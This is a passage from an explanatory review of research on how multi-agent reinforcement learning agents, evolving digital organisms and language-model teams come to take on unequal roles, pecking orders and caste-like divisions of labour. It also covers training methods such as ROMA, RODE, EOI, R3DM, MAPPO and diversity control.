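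In Commons Harvest, which has no river, seven agents eat from six patches of apples, and a patch never grows back once it is empty. The untrained model with the menu harvested about 77 apples, and training raised this only to 98. However, the untrained agents had destroyed every patch by about step 200, while the trained team kept two or three alive until the end, at step 400. Roughly two agents harvested while the others waited. A single shared adapter did nearly as well as separate ones here, with 90 apples against 96, presumably because agents that all hold back a little can also keep a patch alive.

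### Paying someone to clean

Both Radke's teams and Mao and Perrault's agents shared rewards by a fixed rule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, let the agents learn how much to share and with whom. Their method, RESVO, gives agent $j$ the training reward

$$\tilde r_j = w_{jj}\,r_j + \sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij}\,r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is what agent $i$ earns in the game and $w_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of it that also counts for $j$. If a picker eats 60 apples and sets its fraction for the cleaner at 0.4, the cleaner gets a training reward of 24 without eating anything. If it stops cleaning, that reward disappears with the apples.

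The picker learns to give the cleaner part of its reward because doing so brings in apples. The method updates every agent's policy under the current sharing fractions, plays new episodes, and adjusts each agent's fractions in the direction that raises that agent's own earnings. In a two-agent Cleanup game, one agent became the cleaner and the other the picker, and the picker kept sharing its reward with the cleaner throughout training. Two other methods for learning how to share produced hardly any cleaning.

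With ten agents, RESVO earned about twice as much as LIO, an earlier method in which agents also send each other rewards but keep changing roles. Li and colleagues think fixed roles help because a stable group of cleaners can learn to work together. Some of that stability came from the designers, who set the method to look for two kinds of role. Performance fell when that number was much too low or too high.

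However, the agents share reward only in the training signal. The fractions need not add up to one, so a picker can give reward to a cleaner without losing any of its own. The cleaner still eats no apples, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that fixed roles may be unfair for this reason.

### Who bears the cost

A caste-like role is a lasting role that carries a fixed advantage or disadvantage for its holder. Full-time cleaning is such a role if advantage is measured in apples. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, measured this directly by training groups of five agents, each with its own networks, using nine different methods. Under eight of the methods, the group split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest agents did between 71% and 100% of the cleaning. In four groups, the poorest agent ended with an income near zero. Its income levelled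 off within the first two million of five million training steps and never recovered.

One of the most productive methods was also one of the least equal. It rewarded each agent for the others' apples as well as its own, and the group harvested 1,530 apples per episode, compared with 248 for ordinary selfish learners, but the poorest agent ate none. Rewarding agents for the others' apples is close to giving them all a shared reward, and in the two-agent example a shared reward gives both agents 30 whichever of them cleans. This removes the incentive to free ride, along with any incentive to keep one agent from doing all the cleaning.

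The exception penalized inequality. Each agent estimated what it would have earned in another's place, including apples that were about to grow, and lost reward when the outcomes differed. The forecast turned out to be important. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor if only past apples count, and agents with a strong aversion to being ahead then stop eating altogether. With the forecast, each agent took about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, not far above the 40% of an equal split. (Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, had reached a similar conclusion: altruism made agents contribute, and a preference for fairness made them do so mutually.)

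With five agents, the even division cost about 12% of the harvest, which is within the margin of error. But the cost varied with the size of the group. The next table compares the method that rewarded others' apples with whichever inequality penalty left the poorest agent best off:

| Agents | Rewarding others' apples: harvest (poorest agent) | Penalizing inequality: harvest (poorest agent) |
|---|---|---|
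| 3 | 1,010 (0) | 820 (216) |
| 5 | 1,530 (0) | 1,353 (252) |
| 7 | 2,609 (0) | 1,069 (116) |

With seven agents, the fairer group harvested 59% less. A fixed split can therefore be much more efficient than the alternatives that current methods find. A better method might let seven agents take turns and still harvest nearly as much as with a fixed split, since the rules don't require the same agents to clean every time.

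Besides chance, a small and arbitrary advantage in starting position can permanently decide which agents clean the river. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, a 2025 paper, two of four agents started every episode near the orchard and the other two near the waste. Training on the group's total reward turned one of the agents near the orchard into a monopolist and one of those near the waste into its cleaner.

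### What produces the split

The action format is the least likely of the possible causes to apply generally. The agents in Radke's and Mohamed's studies chose individual moves without a menu and still divided into pickers and cleaners. The menu probably mattered for Mao and Perrault's agents because they were small language models that could barely act without it.

Agents don't need separate weights to specialize, either. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in a harder version of Cleanup, in which agents also had to discover which tool combinations removed which waste. Each team was five copies of one model, with no further training and no assigned roles. The copies played five rounds on the same map and differed only in their experience and the notes they kept, so any specialization arose during the task and existed only in their contexts.

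To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated its effective number of cleaners, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the work. A team of five scores 5 if all of them clean equally, and 2 if two split the cleaning equally while the other three free ride. This number fell from round to round for nearly every model. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

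A falling number can mean efficient specialization or free riding, and the total amount of cleaning helps tell them apart. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B kept both their cleaning and their harvests high. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later rounds and earned less. With only three maps per model, these differences are tentative.

Of the possible causes of unequal roles, the reward has the best evidence. Mohamed and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the game and the separate networks the same, and the results ranged from an agent getting no apples to a nearly even division. A shared reward may therefore solve free riding but still leave some agents with skills that the others lack. In Mao and Perrault's team of agents, for example, the harvest depended on three cleaners, and the eaters may never have learned to take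 over the cleaning.

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team and rewarded each agent only for the apples it harvested. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team harvested more than any team of identical models except the all-Claude one. The models that cleaned the least gained the most, while Claude earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies.

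## Pecking orders and castes in simulated populations

In Cleanup, the poorest agents were poor because they did the group's work. Agents can also become unequal when there is no work to divide, if two of them compete for a prize that only one can take. Many animals settle such contests with a dominance hierarchy, or pecking order, in which the same member of a pair gives way almost every time. Ant colonies have castes, such as queens and workers. In the strict sense, a caste is a role that is permanent, passes to the next generation and leaves its holder better or worse off than others. In the experiments below, reinforcement learning produced a pecking order and unequal occupations, but only simulated evolution produced a caste in the strict sense.

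### Learning who gives way

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained populations of six agents on the game of Chicken. Two agents meet, and each plays either hawk (it escalates) or dove (it yields). These are the rewards, with A's first:

| | B plays dove | B plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| A plays dove | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| A plays hawk | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

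In each episode of the group version, called Chicken Coop, the six agents form three random pairs and each pair plays one round. Each agent observes only its opponent's number. Each has its own network and learns from its own score with a standard algorithm, and nothing in the reward refers to rank. Any ranking therefore comes from training, and the agents differ in their weights.

Suppose B plays hawk against A with probability $p$. A's expected payoff is $5(1-p) - 10p = 5 - 15p$ from hawk and $-2p$ from dove, so hawk is better only if $p$ is below 5/13, or about 0.38. If both agents start by choosing at random, each would do better by playing dove, and training pushes both towards it. Once one of them plays dove often enough, the other does better by playing hawk, and the same feedback as between the two cooks leaves one agent nearly always playing hawk and the other dove.

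Rachum and colleagues measured dominance by comparing how often each agent in a pair played hawk against the other. If the shares differed by more than 0.55, they counted the more aggressive agent as dominant. For example, an agent that plays hawk 90% of the time against a partner that plays it 10% of the time is well over the threshold. Six agents form 15 pairs, and the relationships within those pairs make up the hierarchy.

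The 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The rest were straight rankings from first to last, although only 720 of the 32,768 possible ways to settle 15 relationships are straight. One likely reason is that an agent uses the same network against every opponent, so learning to escalate against one makes it slightly more likely to escalate against the others. (Biologists know a similar pattern in animals as the winner effect.)

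The shape of the hierarchy was therefore easy to predict, but not which agent would hold each rank. If each of the 17 cyclic hierarchies appeared once, the other 283 populations produced 231 different straight rankings. Drawing 283 times at random from the 720 possible rankings would produce about 234 different ones. As far as one can tell from these numbers, chance decided which agent ended up on top.

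The luck had lasting effects. If every agent keeps to its place in a straight ranking, the top agent averages 5 points per round, the second 3.6, and the rest 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2. The bottom two would be better off if all six always yielded and scored 0. But that arrangement is unstable because any agent could then earn 5 by playing hawk.

The ranking depends on the agents' ability to recognize one another. Rachum and colleagues tested this by sometimes replacing the opponent's number with a random one, training ten populations at each of eleven noise levels. The gap in aggression within pairs widened as agents saw the right number more reliably. An agent that cannot tell its opponents apart cannot yield to one and escalate against another.

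### Enforcing a ranking and passing it on

A low-ranking agent that plays hawk against a dominant one usually meets hawk in return and scores −10 instead of −2. Rachum and colleagues call this enforcement and describe every agent above the bottom rank as an independent enforcer, but habit is enough to explain the behavior. The dominant agent keeps playing hawk, which usually earns it 5 points, even though it scores 15 points less in this case. It would do better to yield if its opponent played hawk in more than about 38% of their meetings. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, agents did change ranks, holding one for some generations of training before moving to another.

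The rankings could also outlast most of the agents that formed them. Rachum and colleagues took up to four agents from each of ten trained populations and added untrained newcomers to make new groups of six. Each newcomer took the number of the agent it replaced. In groups with two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched those in the old population, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The newcomers had never met the agents they replaced, so they must have learned their places from the two experienced ones. Presumably a newcomer that often wins against the experienced agents learns to escalate, and then does the same with other newcomers.

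So a developer who replaces the agents in a group a few at a time could preserve the old ranking, while replacing them all at once would produce a new one at random. However, the evidence comes from a game with two actions, and agents that can observe more than a number may have other ways to settle a contest.

Rachum and colleagues also compared the agents with captive hens and mice. The top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle, as in groups of 12 mice. However, they chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice, so the match shows only that such agents can reproduce the pattern.

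### Leaders without a prize

Later studies have looked for hierarchies where agents have no prize to contest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three agents, each with its own network, to push a box past obstacles to a target. They defined the leader as the agent whose position and speed most affected what the others did. If $|\nabla_{ji}|$ is how strongly a small change in agent $i$'s state alters agent $j$'s action, then agent $i$'s score is

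$$D_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(|\nabla_{ji}| - |\nabla_{ij}|\right).$$

The agent that started directly behind the box usually led while the team pushed straight ahead, and one of the side agents led during turns. But this depended on the random seed. In one layout, the middle agent led throughout in three of six training runs, while in the other three the lead changed with the phase of the task. Both patterns also appeared in the other two layouts.

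By this definition a hierarchy is almost bound to appear. The three scores add up to zero, so unless all of them are exactly zero, one agent has the highest score and counts as the leader. The size and stability of the differences are more informative. Chen and colleagues also credit changes of leader during a task partly to "effort" (meaning learning), but the teams they studied had already finished training. Training had produced policies that respond to the situation, and the situation then determined who led. The reward has no term for influence, so leading in this sense is closer to guiding teammates than to holding a place in a pecking order.

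Language models may acquire rank from a prompt rather than learn it through repeated contests. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) concludes that they respond to explicit instructions about authority without developing the deeper social reasoning behind human hierarchies.

### Digital organisms that divide their labour

Lasting roles can also emerge through evolution. In Avida, a research platform for digital evolution, the agents are short computer programs that copy themselves. Copying introduces random mutations, and programs that copy themselves faster take over the available space. A behaviour spreads because the programs that have it leave more copies, whereas in reinforcement learning an algorithm adjusts the weights of an existing agent.

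In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality* (2012), Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues rewarded simulated organisms for solving logic tasks but delayed them whenever they switched tasks. As this delay grew, more groups evolved a division of labour. According to *Division of labor offers insight into the evolution of multicellular life* (2012), a news release from Michigan State University, the members of each group were genetically identical. Some solved simple tasks and sent the results to neighbours, which used them to solve harder, better-rewarded ones. Members differed in what they received and where they were, much as language models that share weights can specialize because their contexts differ.

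In many groups with high switching costs, organisms could no longer perform tasks alone. When the researchers isolated them, in a kind of removal test, they could not even copy themselves, although each had the group's complete genome. An agent with the same code as a specialist may therefore be unable to do the specialist's work without the rest of the group.

Other models also link specialization to penalties for switching tasks, with some exceptions. In *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor*, simulated workers with simple evolved neural networks did not specialize at all when switching carried no penalty. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* found that specialization evolved when switching took time. It also evolved when specializing saved no time, if selection strongly favoured having more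 workers on one task than on another.

Groups can also divide work according to how dangerous it is. In *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (2011), Goldsby's doctoral dissertation, groups had to perform each of two tasks 250 times before they could replicate, and one of the tasks killed the organism performing it 25% of the time. Organisms evolved to leave the deadly task until later in life. In one set of runs, they performed the safe task at an average age of about 453 cycles and the deadly one at about 750. One successful organism performed the safe task, copied itself, did both again, and then repeated the deadly task until it died. The age difference disappeared when neither task was dangerous. When both tasks were dangerous, the organisms kept to the order in their ancestor's program, and many groups lost the ability to replicate.

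### Cells that do the dirty work

In the dissertation's experiments, every organism could reach the dangerous job if it lived long enough. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) studied a more permanent split between cells that can found a new body and cells that only work for the existing one. According to the hypothesis, this split can evolve when useful work damages the genes of the cell that does it.

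One simulation had 400 bodies of up to 25 cells each. Every body started as one cell, and its cells collected resources by computing any of nine logic functions. When a body had 500 units of resources, it reproduced. The simulation picked one of its eligible cells at random to found a new body, which replaced an existing one. Selection therefore favoured bodies that gathered resources quickly and passed on working programs. Computing any function but one risked altering each instruction in the cell's own program. A cell could also execute an instruction that made it ineligible to found a body, and its daughter cells inherited that status.

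The result depended on the level of damage. When each harmful function a cell computed had a 0.00075 chance of altering each of its instructions, about 72% of cells ended up ineligible, and they did 99% of the harmful work. The average worker cell computed 64 harmful functions, and the average reproductive cell computed fewer than one. At that rate, a worker's computations would alter about 5% of its instructions, while the reproductive cells' programs stayed almost intact.

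The split hardly appeared when the work was harmless or nearly harmless, because reproductive cells needed no protection. It also declined when the work was extremely harmful. At ten times the risk, 64 computations would alter about 38% of a cell's instructions, probably breaking the cell before it could contribute much.

In the family lines that Goldsby and colleagues traced back, the work became unequal before reproduction did. Some cells that could still found bodies began to do most of the harmful work, and their lines later became ineligible to found them. A control experiment supports this order. When the researchers spread the damage equally across all eligible cells, only 6% of cells became ineligible, instead of 72%.

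A worker cell that regains the ability to reproduce has an advantage within its own body because it may found the next one. Goldsby and colleagues added such defectors to populations that had already evolved the split between worker and reproductive cells. The defectors spread at first, then died out because they founded new bodies with damaged programs.

Bodies could also perform more dangerous functions when they had workers to bear the damage. In an environment where each function was more harmful than the one before, 27 of 30 populations evolved worker cells, and 24 of those 27 performed the most harmful function. When the researchers disabled the instruction that made cells ineligible, only 3 of 30 populations performed it. In this system, specialization concentrated harmful work in a few members and also let a group sustain more of it.

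### Robots on a slope

When leafcutter ants harvest trees, some often cut leaves and drop them while others carry the fallen pieces to the nest. In *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015) gave four simulated robots a similar job, bringing objects from the top of a slope to a nest at the bottom. The robots climbed at a tenth of their speed on flat ground, but objects dropped on the slope slid down by themselves and collected in a pile, or cache.

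The researchers first wrote the possible roles themselves. They made each robot permanently a dropper, a collector or a generalist, and tested every mix. The best teams were two droppers and two collectors on the slope, with 144 objects in 5,000 simulated seconds, and four generalists on flat ground, with 120.

In the second version, evolution had to build the behaviour from simple parts such as moving towards a light, wandering, picking up and dropping. Selection acted only on the number of objects a team brought home. After 2,000 generations, 13 of 22 runs had teams in which most objects were handled by more than one robot. The best team retrieved 135 objects, close to the hand-written optimum. Some of the other runs got stuck with generalists, although dividing the work would have been better. Some of the trained cooks did the opposite and specialized where generalists would have earned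 more. On flat ground, no team evolved a division of labour, so the slope was as important here as the single pot was in the kitchens.

All four robots in a team had identical controllers. In a typical case they all climbed to the source first, and as the cache filled, some switched to collecting. A collector that found no objects in the cache continued up the slope and became a dropper. Evolution had produced the rules for changing roles, but the roles arose during the task and depended on the size of the cache. Losing a dropper would probably be less serious for this team than for one with fixed roles, since the cache would shrink and another robot would climb up to replace the lost dropper.

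### Builders and gatherers in a market

Some agents have different abilities from the start. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a small simulated economy built to study taxes. Four agents move around a map gathering wood and stone, which they can trade for coins or use to build houses, at one unit of each per house. A house earns its builder 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins, depending on the agent's building skill. The program assigns these skills and the starting locations at random. An agent's reward rises with its coins, though each extra coin adds less than the last, and falls with the labour it performs.

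In a typical episode without taxes, the two least skilled agents built nothing. One gathered wood, the other gathered stone, and both sold what they gathered. The most skilled agent did almost nothing but build. The third agent built several houses early on and then switched to gathering and selling.

Differences in skill make this trade worthwhile. The least skilled agent earns 11.3 coins by building a house from one unit of wood and one of stone, while the most skilled earns 22.2. If the most skilled agent buys those materials from the least skilled for 16 coins, the seller gets 4.7 more than it would by building, and the buyer still makes 6.2, ignoring labour costs. Location also matters, because wood and stone grow in separate clusters and water blocks much of the map.

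To use these differences, the agents had to learn that selling could earn more than building, what to bid, and when to change jobs. Nobody assigned the occupations, but the designers built in unequal skills and starting locations, which Zheng and colleagues say are the main causes of both specialization and inequality in their economy. The economy is therefore weaker evidence than Chicken Coop that identical agents take on different roles, because the agents in Chicken Coop differ only in each agent's number and random initial weights.

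All four agents share one network, which takes each agent's skill as an input. The program assigns skills at random, so the network has to learn every occupation. A poor gatherer runs the same policy as the rich builder and would presumably build if it received the builder's skill. The agents specialize because their inputs differ, and the environment, not the weights, limits what a gatherer can earn.

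Taxes can change the payoffs. The 2021 paper on the project, *The AI Economist*, found that the economy without taxes was always the most productive and the least equal. Higher tax rates made incomes more equal but reduced output, because the agents had less reason to work.

### Which of these roles are castes

| Role | Permanent? | Inherited? | Unequal payoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in Chicken Coop | Yes at low learning rates | Partly: newcomers tend to learn the rank that went with their number | Yes |
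| Deadly work late in life | No | Organisms inherit the schedule, but all of them follow it | Not over a whole life |
| Worker cell | Yes | Yes, by its daughter cells | Yes: it can found no new body |
| Dropper or collector (evolved) | No | No | No: selection uses one team score |
| Builder or gatherer | No: skills change between episodes | No | Yes |

Only the worker cells meet all three conditions, partly because the designers wrote the instruction that makes a cell ineligible and the rule that its daughters inherit the status. Evolution determined whether cells used the instruction and which cells did the harmful work. In *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation*, Gao, Park and colleagues (2021) studied when such permanence can itself evolve. They found that, among other conditions, changing a cell's type must carry a penalty and even a few worker cells must help the organism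 considerably.

The robots could not have evolved inherited roles, because every team consisted of four copies of one controller. Such roles can evolve in populations with more variety. In *Evolution of heritable behavioural differences*, Vásárhelyi, Meszéna and Scheuring (2015) modelled groups drawn at random from a population to do a two-part job. Selection produced consistent behavioural differences that offspring inherited.

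Gradient training makes small adjustments to an agent's weights and produces no offspring. The lowest-ranked agent in Chicken Coop loses nearly every contest, but training never removes it from the population. In an evolving population, a role that brings little reward tends to disappear along with the agents that hold it, unless something protects the role.

Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) showed in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* that competition between groups can provide that protection. Organisms chose among five tasks, and the most rewarded task gave them twice the running speed of the least rewarded. When organisms competed only within their group, groups performed an average of 0.8 different tasks. When groups also competed with one another, and those with the widest range of tasks won, the average was 4.5. Letting 5% of offspring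 move to another group reduced the average to 3.0, and letting 20% move reduced it to 2.1.

A shared reward, like the one that kept some agents cleaning in Cleanup, can replace some of this competition between groups, but it does not provide inheritance. The closest thing to inheritance in these experiments is the transplant in Chicken Coop, where the newcomers inherited no weights and learned their ranks from the agents they met.

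## Training methods that create roles or fix how different agents are

The roles in the kitchens, the Cleanup game and Chicken Coop came from the task, the reward and chance. Researchers have also built training methods that act on roles directly. Some add an incentive for agents to adopt distinct roles, while others keep the incentives unchanged and force the agents' policies to differ by an amount the designer chooses. In both cases, the agents learn during training what each role involves.

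### ROMA: roles drawn from what an agent sees

ROMA, which Wang and colleagues tested on StarCraft battles in 2020, aims for a middle ground between one network for all agents and a separate one for each. It lets agents share what they learn when they do similar jobs.

ROMA's role encoder, a neural network, takes an agent's current observation $o_i$ and outputs the mean and spread of a three-dimensional Gaussian. ROMA draws the agent's role $\rho_i$, a list of three numbers, from that distribution, and a second network turns the role into the weights of the agent's policy. All agents use the same two networks, so an agent that moves into another's situation tends to receive the other's role. The specialization is therefore context-level, even though the agents run different policy weights at any given moment.

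With nothing to steady them, roles could change with every small change in what an agent sees. Wang and colleagues therefore add a training term that ties an agent's role to its past behaviour. The term is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(\tau_i;\rho_i\mid o_i)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\rho_i\mid\tau_i,o_i)}{p(\rho_i\mid o_i)}\right].$$

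Here $\tau_i$ is the agent's history of observations and actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over situations. The numerator is the probability of the role given both the history and the current observation, and the denominator is its probability given the current observation alone. If two roles are equally likely given the current observation, and adding the history makes one of them certain, the mutual information is one bit.

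Since the numerator is too hard to compute, ROMA trains another network, $q$, to guess the role from the history, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_I=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\rho_i\mid o_i)\,\|\,q(\rho_i\mid\tau_i,o_i)\big)\right].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the guess matches the real distribution and grows as the two move apart. A role that the agent's history does not suggest therefore raises the loss. (Strictly speaking, the mutual information in ROMA is always zero. The role depends only on the current observation, so the history adds nothing once that observation is known. The loss still discourages roles that $q$ finds hard to predict, which is probably what steadies them.)

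Steady roles could still be the same for everyone, so another term separates them. For every pair of agents $i$ and $j$, ROMA aims for

$$I(\rho_i;\tau_j\mid o_j)+d(\tau_i,\tau_j)>U.$$

The first part measures how well agent $i$'s role fits agent $j$'s behaviour, and $d$ is a learned score for how much the two agents' behaviour differs. Both run from 0 to 1, and $U$ is 1. If the role fits at 0.9, a difference just above 0.1 is enough, but if it fits at 0.1, the difference must exceed 0.9. Two agents must therefore either suit the same role or behave very differently. Training also keeps as many of the differences as possible at zero, so that the team does not split into more roles than it needs. With this requirement written as a loss $\mathcal{L}_D$, the complete objective is

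$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{TD}+\lambda_I\mathcal{L}_I+\lambda_D\mathcal{L}_D.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{TD}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which measures errors in predicting the team's future reward. The weights $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_D$ are 0.0001 and 0.01.

In a battle of ten Marines against eleven, the agents' roles first depended on their positions, which helped them form an arc around the enemy. A few steps later the roles depended on health, and the healthiest Marines moved forward to draw fire while injured ones shot from behind. In another battle, with mixed units, the one medical unit's role became distinct first, and the team began to win at about that time. The roles of the two kinds of soldier separated later. Without the two extra terms, the team never won this battle. The separation term contributed most of the gain, and the steadiness term helped only slightly on its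 own.

### Limiting actions and rewarding recognizable agents

*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) defines a role as a restricted set of actions. The method learns what each action does to the enemy and to the agent's surroundings, then groups actions with similar effects. In a battle where all the enemies were alike, it found three groups: attacking, moving towards the enemy and moving away. Every few steps, a selector shared by all agents gives each agent a role, and the agent can use only that role's actions until the next selection.

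RODE had the best results on 10 of 14 StarCraft maps, including all nine of the harder ones, and the methods it beat included ROMA. Most of its advantage came from restricting which actions each role could use. RODE did much worse when every role could use every action or when roles had random sets of actions. With random sets, it did no better than QMIX, a standard method in which agents share a network that scores their actions and a second network combines the scores into an estimate for the team.

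EOI, a method that Jiang and Lu (2020), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, introduced, rewards agents for being recognizable. It trains a classifier to guess which agent made a given observation, and changes agent $i$'s reward to

$$r+\alpha\,p(i\mid o_i),$$

where $r$ is the team's reward, $p(i\mid o_i)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the right agent, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. An agent that visits one part of a maze slightly more often than the others becomes easier to recognize there, so it earns a larger bonus for going back. This is the feedback that separated the two identical cooks, except that here the designer has built it into the reward. In a maze with four rooms of food, QMIX sent three of its four agents to the same room, while EOI sent one to each.

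Unlike in ROMA and RODE, an EOI role belongs to a particular agent, and in the maze experiments each agent had its own network. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the agent is useful. An agent that sits alone in an empty corner earns the bonus because it is easy to recognize, so $\alpha$ must be small enough for the food to matter more.

### R3DM: roles that change what happens next

*R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) argues that a role should shape what an agent does next. In its example, two firefighting drones start side by side and there are two fires. A method that derives roles from past observations will probably give the drones the same role, and both may fly to the same fire.

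R3DM begins with a step from an earlier method, ACORM. It sorts the agents' histories into a preset number of groups, usually three, and trains a network to give similar role vectors to agents in the same group and dissimilar ones to agents in different groups. It then adds a reward for roles that affect the future. For an agent with history $\tau$ and role vector $z$, the mutual information between the role and the next step is the average of

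$$\log\frac{p(a\mid\tau,z)}{p(a\mid\tau)}+\log\frac{p(o'\mid\tau,z,a)}{p(o'\mid\tau,a)},$$

where $a$ is the agent's next action and $o'$ is what it observes afterwards. The first ratio is large when the role changes what the agent does. The second is large when knowing the role makes the next observation easier to predict. To estimate the second, R3DM trains two models of the environment, one that receives the role and one that does not, and compares their predictions. The method can add up these terms over several future steps, but looking five or ten steps ahead made performance worse, probably because the models' errors accumulated.

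In the drone example, suppose one role sends a drone to the left fire with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Averaged over the two roles, the probability is 0.5, so the action part of the reward is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

for each drone. If both drones have the same role, the average equals each drone's own probabilities and the reward is zero. For agents with the same history, the average of this reward is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the measure of specialization in the kitchen experiments. As with ROMA's combat roles, a high divergence in an R3DM team therefore doesn't show that the task called for specialists.

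Goel and colleagues tested R3DM on six hard StarCraft maps and on SMACv2, a newer version of the benchmark with random starting positions and unit types. They compared it with QMIX and five other methods, using five training runs for each. R3DM raised win rates by up to 20%. One of its clearest successes was in a battle of eight units against nine. The agents trained with ACORM were all attacking together by step 20, and they lost. In the R3DM team, one unit lured three enemies away while the rest split into two groups and beat the weakened main force.

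The gains were less consistent on SMACv2. In five-against-five battles, R3DM won about as often as ACORM, though it collected more reward. In ten-against-eleven battles, every method learned poorly. R3DM learned only slightly faster and improved the win rate for two of the three armies.

The designer has to choose the number of roles, but this choice hardly mattered in the eight-against-nine battle. Teams with two to eight roles ended up with statistically indistinguishable results, though teams with three learned fastest. R3DM also beat ACORM when the researchers removed the step that gives each group of agents a distinct role vector. So the extra reward may help mainly by making agents try a wider range of behaviour, and less by finding the particular roles a battle needs.

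### What one shared policy can do

A much simpler method does well on the same battles. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) gave all agents in a StarCraft team one policy network and trained it on the shared reward alone. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Their main version, MAPPO, also uses information about the whole battle during training to predict future reward.

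With the same amount of training, MAPPO matched or beat RODE on 10 of 14 maps. With more training, it matched or beat RODE's published results on nearly all of them. These are median win rates on four of the harder maps, with the better of two MAPPO variants:

| Battle | RODE | MAPPO, same training | MAPPO, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units against 24 weaker ones | 65.6% | 93.8% | 100% |
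| 27 Marines against 30 | 96.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 89.8% | 51.6% | 90.6% |
| 8 mixed units against 9 | 96.8% | 75.0% | 84.4% |

RODE's roles seem to have sped up learning in the last two battles. But a team can win most battles on these maps without a mechanism for creating roles, which fits Mieczkowski and colleagues' finding that generalists suffice in StarCraft. In six short football drills, MAPPO also did at least as well as CDS, a method that rewards agents for behaving differently from one another. MAPPO scored from corners 65.5% of the time, compared with 3.8% for CDS.

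Comparing RODE and ROMA with MAPPO doesn't isolate the effect of roles, because RODE and ROMA also use a different learning algorithm, building on QMIX. Testing MAPPO with and without a role mechanism would isolate it. Agents that share a policy can still take on different roles, so the results show only that StarCraft teams often don't need an explicit role mechanism. Goel and colleagues did not compare R3DM with MAPPO, so it is unclear how much of R3DM's advantage would remain against it.

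### Measuring how differently agents would act

Methods that fix the amount of difference need a way to measure it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, as Mieczkowski and colleagues used it, compares what two cooks did, wherever each happened to be standing. System neural diversity compares what they would do in the same place. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, define it in two steps:

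$$d(i,j)=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}W_2\big(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\big),\qquad \mathrm{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(i,j).$$

Here $O$ is a set of observations collected while the team acts, $n$ is the number of agents, and $\pi_i(o)$ is the distribution of actions that agent $i$'s policy gives for observation $o$. The Wasserstein distance, $W_2$, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves with the same spread, it is the distance between their centres. The first formula averages this distance over all observations, and the second averages the result over all pairs of agents.

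The measure can reveal differences between agents that don't show up in the reward. In one experiment, four simulated robots moved to their assigned goals. They ended up with the same reward whether they had four different goals, three, two or one. But their diversity fell as more of them shared a goal, and it approached zero when all four did.

However, a single unusual agent in a large team has little effect on an average over pairs. If one agent is at distance $x$ from all the others, and the others are identical, only $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs differ, so the diversity is $2x/n$. That is $x$ in a team of two but only $0.2x$ in a team of ten. The individual distances $d(i,j)$ are therefore also worth checking when looking for one agent with a risky role.

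The diversity measure also misses specialization that comes from context. It is always zero for copies of one network, even if one copy cooks and the other serves.

### Setting the amount of difference

In Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the measure becomes a setting. Their method, DiCo (short for Diversity Control), gives each agent a policy made up of a part that all agents share, $\pi_h$, and an individual deviation, $\pi_{h,i}$. It then multiplies the deviations by the ratio of the diversity the designer wants to the diversity they currently have:

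$$\pi_i(o)=\pi_h(o)+\frac{\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{des}}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\,\pi_{h,i}(o).$$

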